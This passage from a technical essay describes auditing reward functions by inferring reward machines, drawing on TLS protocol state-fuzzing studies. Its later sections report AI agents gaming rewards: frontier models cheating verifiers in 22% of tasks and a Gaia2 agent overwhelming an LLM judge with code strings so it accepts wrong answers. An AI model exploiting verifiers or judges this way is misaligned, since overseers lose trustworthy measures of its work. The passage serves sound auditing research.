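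A robot can track the state without pursuing the intended goal. To test whether it has learned to fetch coffee or just to follow a route, an auditor can move the coffee machine. If the robot still goes to the old location, it has probably learned the route.

### When to read the code

Reading the reward code, if the auditor has access to it, is usually better than inferring a machine. The bug with the five decorations, for example, would appear as a counter in the code. If the auditor can also run the code on invented events, they can test dco with one function call, without breaking any decorations. This works even for sequences that the environment can't produce, such as reaching the office without coffee in the building with one door. The auditor should first run logged episodes through the code and compare the rewards, to check that it is the version the agent trained with.

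Running the code can also confirm a suspected fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines programming tasks whose tests served as the reward. On a benchmark with known solutions, the audit confirmed exploits by executing them instead of having a person or a language model judge them. It also turned each repair into a new test.

Inference is more useful when the code is unavailable or doesn't explain the reward, as when the reward comes from a neural network or human raters. It can also summarise a long program if the code can be run. L* can query the code thousands of times using little compute, and may reduce it to a diagram that the auditor can compare with the specification.

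### Faults found in network protocols

Automata learning has found faults in widely used software. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, requires a client and a server to exchange messages in a certain order. In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) inferred machines for nine TLS implementations without using their code and found new security flaws in three.

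The machine inferred from Java's TLS library had two paths to the exchange of data where there should have been one. On the extra path, the client skipped the message that switches on encryption, and the server accepted unencrypted data. Oracle released a fix in January 2015, and de Ruiter and Poll confirmed the fix by inferring a machine from the new version. In another library, GnuTLS, a harmless-looking request led to a set of extra states. The machine shrank from 12 states to 7 after the developers corrected the fault.

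The conditions were favourable because the TLS standard defines the messages, the tester can send any of them directly, and a new connection resets the server exactly. For the Java library, the learner used 584 membership queries and 2,458 test sequences, which took 41 minutes, or about 0.8 seconds per sequence. The W-method allowed for two extra states.

De Ruiter and Poll saved many tests by not extending sequences after a server had closed the connection, because every later reply is then the same. In one case, this cut the running time from about four hours to 27 minutes. The shortcut can be risky in a reward audit. If the auditor of the coffee task assumed that nothing can happen after a breakage, the tests would leave out dco, the sequence that exposes H1.

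De Ruiter and Poll note that the method wouldn't find a backdoor that opens after a program receives 100 copies of a message, or errors in how the program reads a message's contents. They also had to judge by hand whether an attacker could exploit the unexpected behaviour. All nine implementations had different machines, partly because the standard leaves details such as error messages open, so a difference from one reference machine isn't necessarily a fault.

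Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, tested TLS implementations at the same time as de Ruiter and Poll and also found the Java flaw. According to de Ruiter and Poll, the first group wrote a reference machine by hand and generated tests from it. An auditor with a complete specification can do the same and skip the inference. De Ruiter and Poll argue that learning without a reference covers more unexpected behaviour, although the two groups also tested different features.

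*Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method under less favourable conditions, to servers over the internet. Learning finished for 1,285 of the 5,851 domains that supported TLS (22%). Most of the others exceeded the time limits of 24 or 72 hours. Delays and differently configured servers behind one address could make the same sequence produce different replies.

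When replies conflicted, Maehren and colleagues repeated the sequence seven times and kept the most common reply. This suits a server whose replies sometimes arrive late, but it could hide a rare reward. If the reward code gives a forbidden bonus 10% of the time, the bonus has only about a 0.3% chance of being the majority result in seven repeats, so an auditor should keep every result.

Maehren and colleagues also resent suspicious sequences to the server to check that the faults were real and not errors in the inferred machine. They found 11 domains where an attacker could tamper with the start of a connection without the victim noticing, and two where an attacker could exploit the server's reactions to break the encryption. A bug in their test software affected another 87 domains, so a replay should also check the testing equipment.

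Reward-machine studies rarely have the advantages of the original TLS experiments:

| Condition | TLS programs on the researchers' computers | Reward-machine studies |
|---|---|---|
| Producing an event | The tester sends a message | An agent usually has to bring the event about |
| Reset | A new connection | Often exact, but mainly because the environment is simulated |
| Events | The standard defines them | Researchers usually define them for each task |
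| Cost | Minutes to hours per program | Up to millions of training steps per task |
| System | Software in everyday use | Mostly small grids and other simulated worlds |

Most of the evidence, with exceptions such as the work of Shehab and colleagues with data from mice, comes from tasks in which the researchers wrote the reward machine themselves. These studies show that the algorithms can recover a known machine, but they provide little evidence that an auditor could find an unknown fault in a large system. *FORM* (2025) warns that learning a reward machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states or observable events grows.

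### Rewards of language-model agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have inferred a reward machine from the rewards of language-model agents. The closest work either infers machines from these agents' behaviour or looks for faults in their rewards without inferring a machine.

Cho and colleagues inferred machines with 7 to 43 states from 12 public datasets of agent logs and used them to predict failures. Each state records only the agent's latest activity, so these machines couldn't represent the coffee reward, in which the final o earns 1 in co and 0 in coco even though the last two events are the same. In one set of tasks, a single machine reproduced the logs of four language models. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the surrounding software shapes the order of activities more than the model does. An auditor can therefore learn little from such a machine about what a model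 is trying to achieve.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned Markov chains, which are state machines with transition probabilities, from their hacking agent's logs. In one scenario, after the agent found that it could run any command as administrator, it used this ability immediately in only 30% of cases and explored further first in the rest. The chain shows this inefficiency but not its cause, and it contains no rewards apart from a mark for success or failure at the end.

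The closest existing practice to a reward audit is to have strong models look for exploits. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models tried to cheat in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the verifiers' code. A language-model judge, with human checks, identified successful exploits in 409 tasks (22%). Blocking one exploit can leave others open, and an inferred machine might help find them, but only if its events distinguish honest work from cheating.

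An audit that uses an inferred reward machine can miss some exploits. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The strings overwhelmed the language model that judged the answers, and it accepted wrong ones. A reward machine with the event "wrote an answer" would miss this exploit because the fault is in the text, not the order of events. Automata learning on TLS implementations misses errors in message contents for the same reason.

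*Gaia2* then tested its verifier by changing known correct action sequences and checking whether the verifier still gave the right result. An auditor with this kind of access could write an episode record directly, without training an agent to produce it. Membership queries would then be almost as easy as in the TLS experiments, if the verifier accepts invented records and a small set of events captures what it responds to. Graders that respond to the wording of an answer probably don't meet the second condition.

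An agent may not learn to exploit a flaw in its reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws in a language-model judge a policy exploits after training against that judge. An auditor should report whether the reward has a flaw separately from whether the agent exploits it, because the two claims need different evidence.

### Three verdicts

A machine is reliable within stated bounds if it meets all of these criteria:

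- The auditor fixed the events independently and checked the detectors.
- The traces come from the version of the reward under audit, and no unexplained clashes remain.
- Traces support every transition that the audit question depends on.
- The machine passed tests with a stated limit on extra states or a stated error rate for new episodes.
- The auditor replayed every relevant disagreement and corrected the machine where necessary.

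An auditor's verdict has to state the conditions under which it holds. For the coffee task, the W-method with one extra state uses 78 tests, including duplicates. If the inferred three-state machine passes them all, the auditor can conclude that the agent can't earn any reward after breaking a decoration, provided that the reward is deterministic, every episode starts from a full reset and the true machine has at most four states. If the tests are random episodes instead, the auditor can only conclude that errors are rare in episodes of the kind tested.

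If a machine fits the data but important transitions are missing, or if all the traces come from the agent's usual path, the auditor can use it only to choose further tests, not to declare the reward safe. The same applies to a machine inferred from behaviour alone if the question is about the reward. A fault confirmed by a replay is still a solid finding. If dco does earn 1 at the end, the reward has that flaw even if the rest of H1 is wrong.

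A machine isn't usable if the same label sequence still earns different rewards for unknown reasons, if the number of states keeps growing as the log gets longer, or if repeated inference gives different answers to the audit question. It also isn't usable if the audited party chose the events or episodes and the auditor can't check them against raw recordings. In these cases, the auditor needs better events, new data or access to the reward code before inferring another machine.
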